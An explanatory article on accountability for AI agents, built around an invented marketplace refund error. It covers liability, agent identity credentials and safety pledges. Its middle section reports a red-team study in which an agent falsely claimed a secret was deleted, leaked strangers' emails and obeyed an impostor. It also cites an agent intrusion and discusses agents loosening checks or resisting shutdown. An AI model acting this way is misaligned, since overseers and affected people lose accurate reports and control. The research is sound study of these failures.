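# Accountability for AI agents at scale and how it can be enforced

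## AI agents, accountability and the effect of scale

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, without a person approving each step. Whereas a chatbot only answers questions, an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank card can write to their landlord, move a dentist's appointment and buy a train ticket. Companies also use agents to deal with customers, pay invoices and change settings on their computers. Accountability for AI agents concerns who must answer when such an action harms somebody, and how they can be made to do so. Most of the ideas in use today come from political scientists, lawyers and philosophers, who have worked on versions of this question for decades in relation to bureaucracies, corporations and ordinary machines.

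Personal agents reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. In December it opened them to $20 subscribers and to customers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

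Setting up an account is a weak sign of use. Some weeks after Muse launched, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said about a quarter of the people who set it up use it every day. People also spend money through it. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits, and that it plans to charge businesses a fee on sales Muse helps to complete. All of these are consumer figures and nearly all are Meta's own, so they support only a rough estimate that a few million people regularly give tasks to an agent that may have access to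 their accounts.

### A refund that goes wrong

In an invented example, an online marketplace sells goods for thousands of small workshops and lets an AI agent on its help page pay refunds of up to $1,000 without an employee checking them. A shopper writes that a $90 lamp arrived cracked. The agent passes parts of the job to two other agents, called sub-agents, one from a search company to find the order and one from a payment company to move the money. The search sub-agent picks the wrong order, so the payment sub-agent takes $900 from the balance of a carpenter who once sold a dining table to somebody with the shopper's surname. The carpenter's payment to a timber yard then bounces, and the yard cancels the delivery.

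The shopper is the user, the person who gives a deployed agent its task. The marketplace is the deployer, because it put the agent to work and set its permissions, and also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. With a personal agent such as a Dot, one person usually fills all three roles. The software company that built the agent product is the developer. The delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which the task and its permissions pass. The carpenter is not part of it, since she gave no instruction, took no part in the sale of the lamp, and learns what happened from her bank.

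Everyone in the chain has a plausible defence. The shopper described the lamp truthfully. The marketplace bought a product with a good record. The developer told deployers in its manual to check order numbers before paying. The search company returned its best match, with a confidence score that nobody read, and the payment company carried out a valid instruction.

### What accountability consists of

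*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Many writers on algorithms have borrowed this definition.

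Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them separates being held to account from volunteering information. Nobody has to suffer a penalty for the relationship to exist, and the forum need not impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement often has no power to punish it, but parliament can put pressure on the minister. Transparency alone is not accountability, since an organisation can publish everything without any particular body examining it.

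Suppose the carpenter complains on the help page and the same agent replies with a clear, accurate description of the mix-up. She now has an account of what happened, but she has no accountability if no one at the marketplace has to answer her next question, no one can rule that the refund was wrong, and nothing happens to the marketplace if it ignores her. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same test to AI and takes the strict view that there is no accountability at all without a sanction. His model is Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on their king in 1215. It provided for a body of 25 barons, let any four of them bring a complaint to the king, and backed the complaint with armed force. Kun judged in 2025, without measurements to support this, that neither market pressure nor law was yet strong enough to hold AI products to account reliably.

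The narrow definition of accountability is one of many. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term. The paper's own survey notes that, besides punishing the responsible party, a forum may require it to correct the error, pay compensation, or guarantee that the error will not happen again. The carpenter wants the $900 back and compensation for the lost timber, and she may care less about whether anyone is punished.

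Accountability in this sense differs from moral responsibility, although people often use the terms interchangeably. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, separates three meanings of "responsible" with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of toxin. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she caused the resulting deaths but is not morally responsible for them. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is morally responsible, meaning that others may rightly blame or punish her. In either case, she was also responsible for the duties of her job, such as keeping the room sealed.

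Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm, and the law can place it on a party that nobody blames. Similarly, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a society may choose whom to hold accountable because they can afford to pay, are at the top of an organisation or can explain what happened. The marketplace may therefore have to pay for the carpenter's loss even if the search company's software caused it and no one is morally to blame.

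The agent itself can do one thing expected of the actor, which is to give an account, and Cranefield and Oren want engineers to build agents that do this well. But blame and punishment require someone they can affect, and the handbook chapter concludes that present-day machines do not qualify. The $900 also has to come from someone who has the money.

### Many hands

The marketplace case illustrates what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top distorts the idea of responsibility, and so does blaming everyone together. He proposed judging each official by what that person caused and willed.

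The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996, and later updated her analysis with Cooper and other colleagues. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about how software is developed. Separate teams write separate modules, often on top of other people's code, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware that may fail on its own. Machine learning adds another layer, because developers now build on pre-trained models that are already the work of many people.

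Nissenbaum listed three more barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable. People blame the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. And companies keep ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it in the terms of service. The carpenter could easily get replies that reflect all three.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to handle the problem of many hands inside one organisation. It can treat the organisation as a single actor and hold it to account for the collective result, without working out which employee did what. It can also start with the person in charge and pass blame down the hierarchy, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Courts often take the first approach, and it is appealing for agents because the carpenter should not have to find out which engineer chose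 the $1,000 limit. But it works within one company, and her case involves four. Each can blame the next, so the problem of many hands recurs between companies.

It remains a problem of knowledge, though. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made matters worse. The handbook chapter uses the disaster to show that even when several people are responsible for a harm, it can be hard to find out who was responsible for what, and how much.

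### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, there are too many candidates for blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave no one to blame. With an ordinary machine, he says, the operator is responsible while it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This division depends on the operating manual, which gives the operator control of the machine by describing what it will do.

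This arrangement fails when a machine changes its own behaviour in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program to the traffic in the building, and no one operating it gave a wrong command. In Matthias's view, we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, and the responsibility gap arises here because nobody had enough control. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines. An agent that plans its own steps raises the same difficulty, even if it learns nothing while in use.

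The main reply disputes the premise about control. The handbook chapter gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, has one, and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of the crash, yet few people would excuse him. He was causally involved, he was able to weigh the risk, and he knew or should have known what sort of accident might follow. On this account, those conditions are enough to make him responsible. People who start an autonomous system therefore don't need to foresee the particular error to be responsible for it, only the kind of error.

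This seems right for the refund, because anyone who lets an agent move money knows that it may one day make a wrong payment. The chapter also names the user as the most obvious person to blame, with the examples of a commander with an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. That fits the marketplace case less well, because the user there is a shopper with a broken lamp who has never heard of the sub-agents. The argument fits the deployer much better, since it set the spending limit and left out the check.

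The chapter concedes, however, that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, and agents with open-ended tasks will produce some such cases. It also argues that even a genuine gap need not be a moral problem, because a programmer can prevent a repeat without anyone taking the blame, and a community can honour a victim in other ways, for example with a funeral. That may be enough to settle questions of blame, which is the chapter's subject, but it doesn't compensate a carpenter who is $900 short.

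For most ordinary failures, then, evidence of who did what is missing, as is an institution able to act on it. People can build both. Cooper and colleagues similarly regard tracing harms through layers of borrowed models as "an addressable technical challenge".

### What scale changes

The problems described so far could arise with one agent and one carpenter. Scale adds a more mundane problem, because one more action costs a deployer almost nothing, while someone has to spend time investigating each disputed action. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* defines the resulting "accountability lag" as the widening gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern it. An institution can make decisions in bulk, but when people contest them, someone has to review each case individually. Agents also leave less time to intervene. Steps that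 used to have pauses between them, when a person could step in, now run as one sequence that may finish before anyone sees the result.

The essay's most striking example involves no AI agent. Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, reportedly used a claims-review system to deny claims in batches, at about 1.2 seconds each. Patients received a vague letter and had to appeal. The case is instructive because doctors remained formally responsible for every denial but no longer gave each claim proper attention. Matthias noted the underlying problem in 2004, when he remarked that if a human expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines.

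Suppose 10 million agents each perform 20 actions a day, and people dispute one action in 1,000. That makes 200 million actions and 200,000 disputes a day. At half an hour per dispute, investigating them would take 12,500 people working eight-hour days. Cutting the time to 1.2 seconds per dispute would reduce that to eight or nine people.

The dispute rate is a guess, and the result depends on it. At one in 100,000 there would be 2,000 disputes a day, which 125 investigators could handle. At the original rate, counting only the people who use Muse daily, about 2.5 million on Zuckerberg's figures, gives 50,000 disputes a day. Whatever the rate, disputes grow in step with use unless agents become more reliable at the same pace.

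Stanford Law School's essay proposes measuring "accountability elasticity", which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its operations grow. Economists calculate an elasticity by dividing one percentage change by another, so a marketplace that doubled its agent's workload and hired 10 per cent more investigators would score 0.1. The essay offers no data on real institutions, and it probably overstates how much of this work people must do. Software can retrieve the logs, compare the order with the complaint, and refund the customer before anyone reads her message.

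Cranefield and Oren go further and imagine agents that give accounts and demand them from one another. In their hypothetical earthquake-relief scenario, a human operator questions a late delivery robot, traces the delay to an unmapped obstacle and a rule about when to request a new map, and changes the rule. The operator also postpones drone maintenance to allow more mapping flights. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor asks why. The scenario isn't evidence, but its division of labour is plausible. Machines can produce accounts with little effort, but a person still has to decide what to change and answer for the decision. The lag should therefore be greatest in contested cases, where the facts are known and the parties still disagree.

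The carpenter's case is likely to be one of those once the marketplace and its suppliers start disagreeing about who pays. To help her, a system must be able to answer five questions. Who acted, the marketplace's agent or one of the sub-agents it called? For whom was it acting, given that a shopper made the request and a marketplace set the terms? What authority did it have to take money from a seller who had no part in the sale? What evidence can she use to show that her $900 paid for someone else's lamp, and who holds that evidence? Who can order the marketplace to pay her, and what are the consequences if it refuses?

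## Stated responsibility and enforceable responsibility

When the carpenter complains about the $900, she may get three answers about responsibility, none of which gets her the money back. The agent on the help page apologises and tells her it has reversed the refund. The marketplace sends a link to its policy on the responsible use of AI. The payment company replies that, under its terms of service, the business that uses its agent is responsible for what the agent does.

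Stated responsibility is responsibility declared in an apology, a policy or a pledge, with no consequence for breaking it. Responsibility is enforceable when a court, a regulator, a contract partner or a technical system can hold an identified party to it. The test is who can enforce it, against whom, and with what consequence. Wording is a poor guide to the difference. A promise to test every agent before release is only a statement on a company's blog, but in a contract it gives the customer grounds to sue if the company breaks it.

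### Apologies and reports from agents

An agent may report that a job is done when it isn't. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents set up with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and messaging channels. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had email and its own virtual machine, where it could store files and run shell commands without restriction. Each also had an owner, who configured it and kept administrative control. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents, and the paper presents eleven case studies, nearly all of them failures.

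In one case, a researcher who was not the owner gave an agent named Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep it secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, so the researcher told it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but under repeated pressure it proposed resetting the whole email account, and the researcher approved this twice. Ash then wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash had only cut off its own access to the mail, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

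Ash's apologies were no more dependable. It had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and when one of them objected, it apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and kept demanding more. Ash said over a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute anyone and replied whenever somebody new wrote to it. It also agreed to leave the chat server, but the researcher had no way to enforce that promise, and Ash's owner cancelled it with one message telling Ash to stay.

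The owner could not rely on Ash either. In an exchange that did not involve the owner, another researcher, who had no authority over Ash, asked it for help with some emails, turned down its suggestions and accused it of breaching privacy. Ash apologised. The researcher then said that time was running out and asked for a list of every email since the previous day. Ash sent 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine other people's emails.

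Impersonation also worked. A researcher changed their display name on Discord, the chat service, to the owner's. Ash noticed the wrong account ID in their existing channel and refused to cooperate. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

These cases do not show how often agents fail. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, which a single example can prove. Calculating a failure rate would require a count of all attempts, and they did not document every unsuccessful one. Several people tried to impersonate the owner before anyone succeeded. The paper also describes five attacks that the agents withstood, at least on the surface. One agent refused to forge a sender's address, and another rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. The participants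 were also trying to cause trouble, and the software was immature. A working delete function would probably have prevented the incident with the password.

The study supports checking the state of the system before believing the agent. The carpenter should check her balance, and the marketplace should check it too before closing her complaint. Asking a second agent may not help. In one failed attack, the attacker emailed two agents, claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. The agents rightly dismissed the claim, but they checked it by asking the supposedly compromised account and then treated each other's agreement as confirmation.

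No one can enforce the apology against the agent, which has no money and no legal standing. A court might treat the agent's promise as the marketplace's own, but the carpenter would then be enforcing it against the marketplace. Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility in agent systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable" under current designs. They studied software rather than the law, and a court could still find someone liable for the leaked emails.

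### Accountability asymmetry

An employee who gave 124 emails to a stranger would know beforehand that she could lose her job, but Ash had no job to lose. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry". The people and institutions around an agent bear the sanctions for its mistakes, while the component that chose the action bears none.

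DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes his main example from scientific computing. An agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The quickest way to make it finish may be to loosen a tolerance or drop a diagnostic check, which would hide the problem the scientists need to see. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career, and that risk affects her choice before she makes it. If an agent does it, engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the prospect of these measures does not deter it beforehand. Even an agent that predicts the change will hide a problem may still make it if the deployment rewards finishing the run.

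One objection is that firms answer for autopilots and medical devices, which nobody expects to fear punishment, so the law should hold firms responsible for AI agents as well. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right and says his own argument depends on it. But he replies that liability affects what an agent does only through the organisation. Unless the firm responds to its liability with controls that work before the agent acts, and keeps evidence for later review, the law takes effect only after the damage is done, and a bad refund goes through even when it is clear who will pay for it.

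Liability can also work in advance. A marketplace that expects to pay for wrong refunds has a reason to lower the $1,000 limit today. The asymmetry matters most where this incentive is weak, for instance because the firm can't pay or because each victim loses too little to sue. Replacing a clerk with an agent also removes a safeguard, because the firm and the clerk both have something to lose from taking $900 from the wrong person, but with an agent only the firm does. The paper doesn't measure how much the clerk's own fear contributes, and DeBardeleben concedes that such pressure is often weak.

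Developers could try to give agents something to lose, such as a reputation or an interest in staying in operation. DeBardeleben accepts that penalties might then deter agents. But most current systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and a language model often retains nothing from one call to the next unless developers build a memory around it. Even an apparent preference can be unstable. When the offended researcher demanded that Ash delete its memory file, it refused to "cease existing as a coherent agent", but the impostor who used the owner's name got it to delete its memory files.

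Making agents responsive to punishment might be more dangerous than failing to do so, because an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its permissions. DeBardeleben argues that punishment would help only if the sanctions were reliable and gave the agent no new reason to evade control. These are demanding conditions. Safer measures can provide some of the same benefit. Revoking an agent's credentials or permissions stops it whether or not it cares about being stopped. A deployer could also put down a deposit that it forfeits when its agent causes harm. This would deter the deployer, which cares about losing money, rather than the agent.

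### Calling agents decision makers

Sanctions can't reach an agent, so blaming it may mean that nobody is penalised. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that everyday vocabulary encourages this. Words like "decision", "learning" and "compliance" come from psychology and the study of organisations, where they describe people with a stake in the outcome. If the marketplace writes that "the agent decided to issue the refund", it leaves out whoever set the spending limit. The paper calls this "institutional responsibility laundering" and treats it as the reverse of the case where an employee takes the blame for a machine. It recommends replacing "decision" with "output selection" and naming a person who answers for each one.

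The word "autonomous" has a similar problem, according to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026). Engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at every step, but for philosophers in the tradition of Kant, autonomy is the capacity to give oneself moral law, which no current AI system has. Blaming a failure on the system's "autonomous behavior" leaves out the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. DeBardeleben likewise objects to the claim that an OpenAI agent "went rogue" when it broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agent was still pursuing its original objective.

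This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Lasser-Chere and colleagues open with the example of Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that professed love for a journalist in 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could leave the model "confused", and limited their length. The researchers suggest that this word led the company to manage the chatbot like a disoriented person, when it could have treated it as a statistical system and monitored it for unusual output. They also acknowledge that they can't show that different words would have produced different engineering.

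Their main example is the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative" techniques. They read this phrase as attributing intent to software. But the ban applies to those who sell or use such systems, so the phrase hasn't moved the legal duty onto the software. People also say that a bank decided to close an account, and they can still sue the bank.

The comparison with a bank is limited because a bank has money and a legal identity. Lasser-Chere and colleagues themselves warn that new words will lead to the same mistakes if the assumptions behind them stay the same. Two of the three work for Redpanda, a software vendor. The carpenter would probably find "output selection" more confusing than "decision". It seems enough to name a responsible party in the sentence, as in "the marketplace's agent took $900 from her balance".

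### Pledges and safety policies

A company can pay damages and fines, so its promises could be enforceable, but most of AI companies' safety promises are voluntary. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government since 2023. They broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13%. The average for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

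A zero means only that the search found no sufficient public documentation, so the scores don't show that companies broke about half of their promises. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and they may have good reasons to keep security measures private. Some signatories also do little model development, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them. The more important finding for enforcement is that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, and an outsider often can't tell whether a company kept a promise quietly or ignored it.

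At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made a promise that is easier to check, to publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage severe risks from their models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

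Publishing a safety framework does little to make a company accountable if the text commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The study graded the documents and did not check what companies did.

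*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. This has already caused a dispute, in which OpenAI defended itself against criticism by calling its own framework "ambiguous". The paper adds that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model is released.

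A company can also withdraw a voluntary pledge. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach danger limits. Its reviewers graded nine companies, and the best overall grade was a C+. The institute is an advocacy group, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the grades partly reflect its own priorities. Its finding about weakened pledges has some independent support, though, because Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their frameworks without clear justification.

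Legislators can turn a pledge into a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework, and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate. At the federal level, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that the White House Accord six companies signed in September 2026 again consists of voluntary commitments.

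Safety frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A developer could follow its framework fully and still sell an agent that takes money from the wrong person.

### What agent developers disclose

For ordinary failures, outsiders need information about the agent itself, and they often can't find it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gathered public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. It asked eight safety questions about each agent and found no information for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was most often missing for agents that businesses use to automate their work, at 66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat products.

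Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports tests and known risks. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, while developers of half the agents referred to a company safety framework. A customer is therefore more likely to find a general policy than test results for the product.

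Some of the gaps would matter directly to the carpenter. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that they tell people by default that they are dealing with AI. They also found no documented way to stop four agents that act on their own.

The index measures what companies publish, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Business customers may receive more information privately. The research team did not test the agents. It gave developers four weeks to correct its entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The data also predate Dots and Muse. But the carpenter has no contract with the developer and can't demand its private documents, so she has to rely on the public record.

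### Terms of service

Unlike apologies and pledges, terms of service are often enforceable by the companies that write them, usually to their own advantage. Suppose the payment company's terms make the marketplace responsible for every transaction by the agent it uses. The payment company can then make the marketplace bear the loss. So the most enforceable of the three answers the carpenter received is the one in which a company declines responsibility.

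The design of agent products already passes some responsibility to customers. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents typically come with built-in safeguards, whereas platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally offer safeguards as optional modules. These platforms also tend to leave customers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. HubSpot, a business software company, makes customers responsible for the safeguards specific to each of its Breeze agents. A contract clause that makes the customer responsible would fit this arrangement, though these findings don't show what the contracts say.

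A reasonable case can be made for such a clause, because the marketplace chose the $1,000 limit and knows far more about its sellers than the company that supplied the agent. But Staufer and colleagues observe that while a platform can't anticipate every use of its agents, the deployer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. If the contract puts every loss on the deployer, the supplier has less reason to fix faults that only it can find. The case for the clause is weaker still for a personal agent, whose user may have clicked "accept" without reading the terms. In many countries, courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers.

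A contract also binds only the parties to it. The carpenter never agreed to the payment company's terms, so those terms alone don't defeat a claim she brings against the company. She did agree to the marketplace's terms for sellers, which may let it deduct refunds from her balance. If those terms cover only refunds on her own sales, the marketplace had no right to the $900, and she has a contract that a court can enforce. A claim against the payment company would be harder to start, because her account history doesn't show whose agent took the money.

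## Linking an agent to a legal person

To reclaim her $900, the carpenter needs to know which agent requested the payment and which company or person it was acting for. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes attribution as two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its principal, which a legal case then joins. If she can't prove which agent acted, she can show that the marketplace uses agents but not that one of them took her money. If she can prove that but not whom the agent acted for, she has evidence only against software, which she can't sue.

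He and colleagues argue that nothing can replace attribution when an agent causes legal harm. Close monitoring may show what an anonymous agent did and still leave the victim with nobody to sue. Future customers can avoid an agent with a bad reputation, but that doesn't compensate anyone it has already harmed. Preventive controls miss some cases, and those are the ones that end up in court. Their argument holds for lawsuits, but many disputes can be resolved without one. If the payment company reversed the $900 payment, the carpenter wouldn't need to know whose agent had requested it.

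### One request from start to finish

If the marketplace had set up proper credentials before the shopper complained about the lamp, an identity provider would first have looked it up in a company register and confirmed that the employee setting up the agent could act for it. For a personal agent, the provider checks the user's passport or face instead.

The agent then generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key. The provider issues a credential, a signed digital statement that this public key belongs to an agent of the marketplace.

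The agent also needs permission to act. The marketplace gives it a token, a kind of digital pass, that allows refunds of up to $1,000 through the payment company for the next ten minutes. When the agent calls the payment sub-agent, it should hand over less authority than it has, for example a refund of up to $90 on the lamp order. It then writes and signs the refund request.

The payment company checks the signature on the request, the provider's signature on the credential, and the token's limits and expiry time. It also checks that nobody has withdrawn the credential. If every check passes, the company makes the payment and keeps the signed request as evidence.

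If the agent later misbehaves, the marketplace can have the agent's credential revoked. How quickly this stops the agent depends on how often the services receiving its requests check the credential. A service that checks only at the start of a session may keep accepting the agent's requests until the session ends, while one that checks every request will refuse the next one.

These checks would have stopped the $900 refund if the agent had passed on a $90 limit for the lamp. With the original $1,000 limit, every check would have succeeded and the money would still have come from the wrong seller.

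### Extending the standards people use to log in

Much of this technology already exists for people. OAuth is a standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password, because the calendar service gives the app a token with limited rights. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and adds a token that identifies the logged-in user.

Both standards have gaps when agents use them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an OAuth token works for only one service, so it can't connect an agent's actions at a bank with its actions at a shop, or connect sub-agents with the agent that created them. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed extending the two standards with what He and colleagues summarise as credentials for the agent itself and delegation chains that others can verify. With such a chain, the payment company could see that a request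 came from a particular sub-agent, which got its permission from the help-page agent, which got its own from the marketplace. An ordinary token might show only that somebody had logged in as the marketplace.

A weakness of this and similar schemes, according to He and colleagues, is that a platform or the scheme itself vouches for the operator's identity. A chain of valid signatures could therefore end at an account opened under a false name.

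Chan and colleagues propose a wider scheme that starts with "identity binding". Somebody verifies a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a car's number plate to its owner. The name need not be public. The agent or its actions can also be linked to more than one party, including, for example, an insurer that has agreed to cover some of the agent's actions.

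Agents would also have certificates, in which a user, a company or an outside auditor vouches for some property of the agent. A certificate might list the tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human review, or how it handles sensitive data. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. It can include the certificates and the link to a legal person. Each copy has its own ID because two copies of the same product can behave quite differently when they work for different people.

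A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. A 2009 study found that the sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate, presumably because dishonest sites had the most to gain from one.

### What the credentials prove

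Each credential supports a narrow claim, and it is easy to read more into it.

| Credential | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | A real person or company passed a check | That this person controls the agent |
| Agent ID | The request came from a particular agent, or at least from someone with its key | That nobody stole the key |
| Certificate | An issuer vouched for some property of the agent on a certain date | That the issuer checked, or that the claim is still true |
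| Delegation token | The principal allowed this kind of action within certain limits | That the principal had the right to allow it, or that this particular action was correct |
| Signed request | Someone with the agent's private key sent exactly this request | That the user wanted it |

Linking an agent to a legal person doesn't prove that the person is legally responsible for what it does. Chan and colleagues expect identity binding to help courts apply existing law, for instance as evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal. But they add that the person linked to an agent may not be fully responsible for its actions, since a manager who reviews its work or its user's employer may share responsibility.

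In the carpenter's case, a signed request would show that the marketplace's agent asked for $900. A court would still have to decide whether the marketplace had any right to her balance, and whether the payment company should have noticed that the lamp cost $90. The token wouldn't help with the first question, because the marketplace can't delegate authority it doesn't have.

McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* that several identity organisations are building tools to verify trust and obtain human approval, because knowing who an agent is doesn't establish what it may do. These organisations include FIDO, an industry alliance that develops login standards, and GLEIF, a foundation that oversees identification codes for companies.

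### NIST's identity project

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to work out how companies should identify their agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project to show how existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, can work for agents. It sets no rules, and much of it consists of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how an agent should prove that it has authority for a specific action, and how a company can tie that action to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it.

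The project will begin with agents inside organisations, where the owner has more control over the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later stage. The first stage would cover the marketplace's agent when it looks up an order in the marketplace's own records, but not a stranger's personal agent that visits the help page.

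The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's writers. Some respondents have a commercial interest in the result. SpruceID, for example, introduces itself in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) as a builder of digital identity wallets.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post that draws on the responses, finds that people commonly give agents their passwords, while others run agents on their computers under their own user accounts. In both cases, services can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to whoever operates it. It acknowledges that this is harder for consumer agents, because a shop has little or no control over how a customer's agent identifies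 itself. FIDO is looking at ways to link an agent's credentials to its user, but the work is at an early stage. NIST also predicts that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy, which seems right for anyone who wants a Dot to buy a train ticket quickly.

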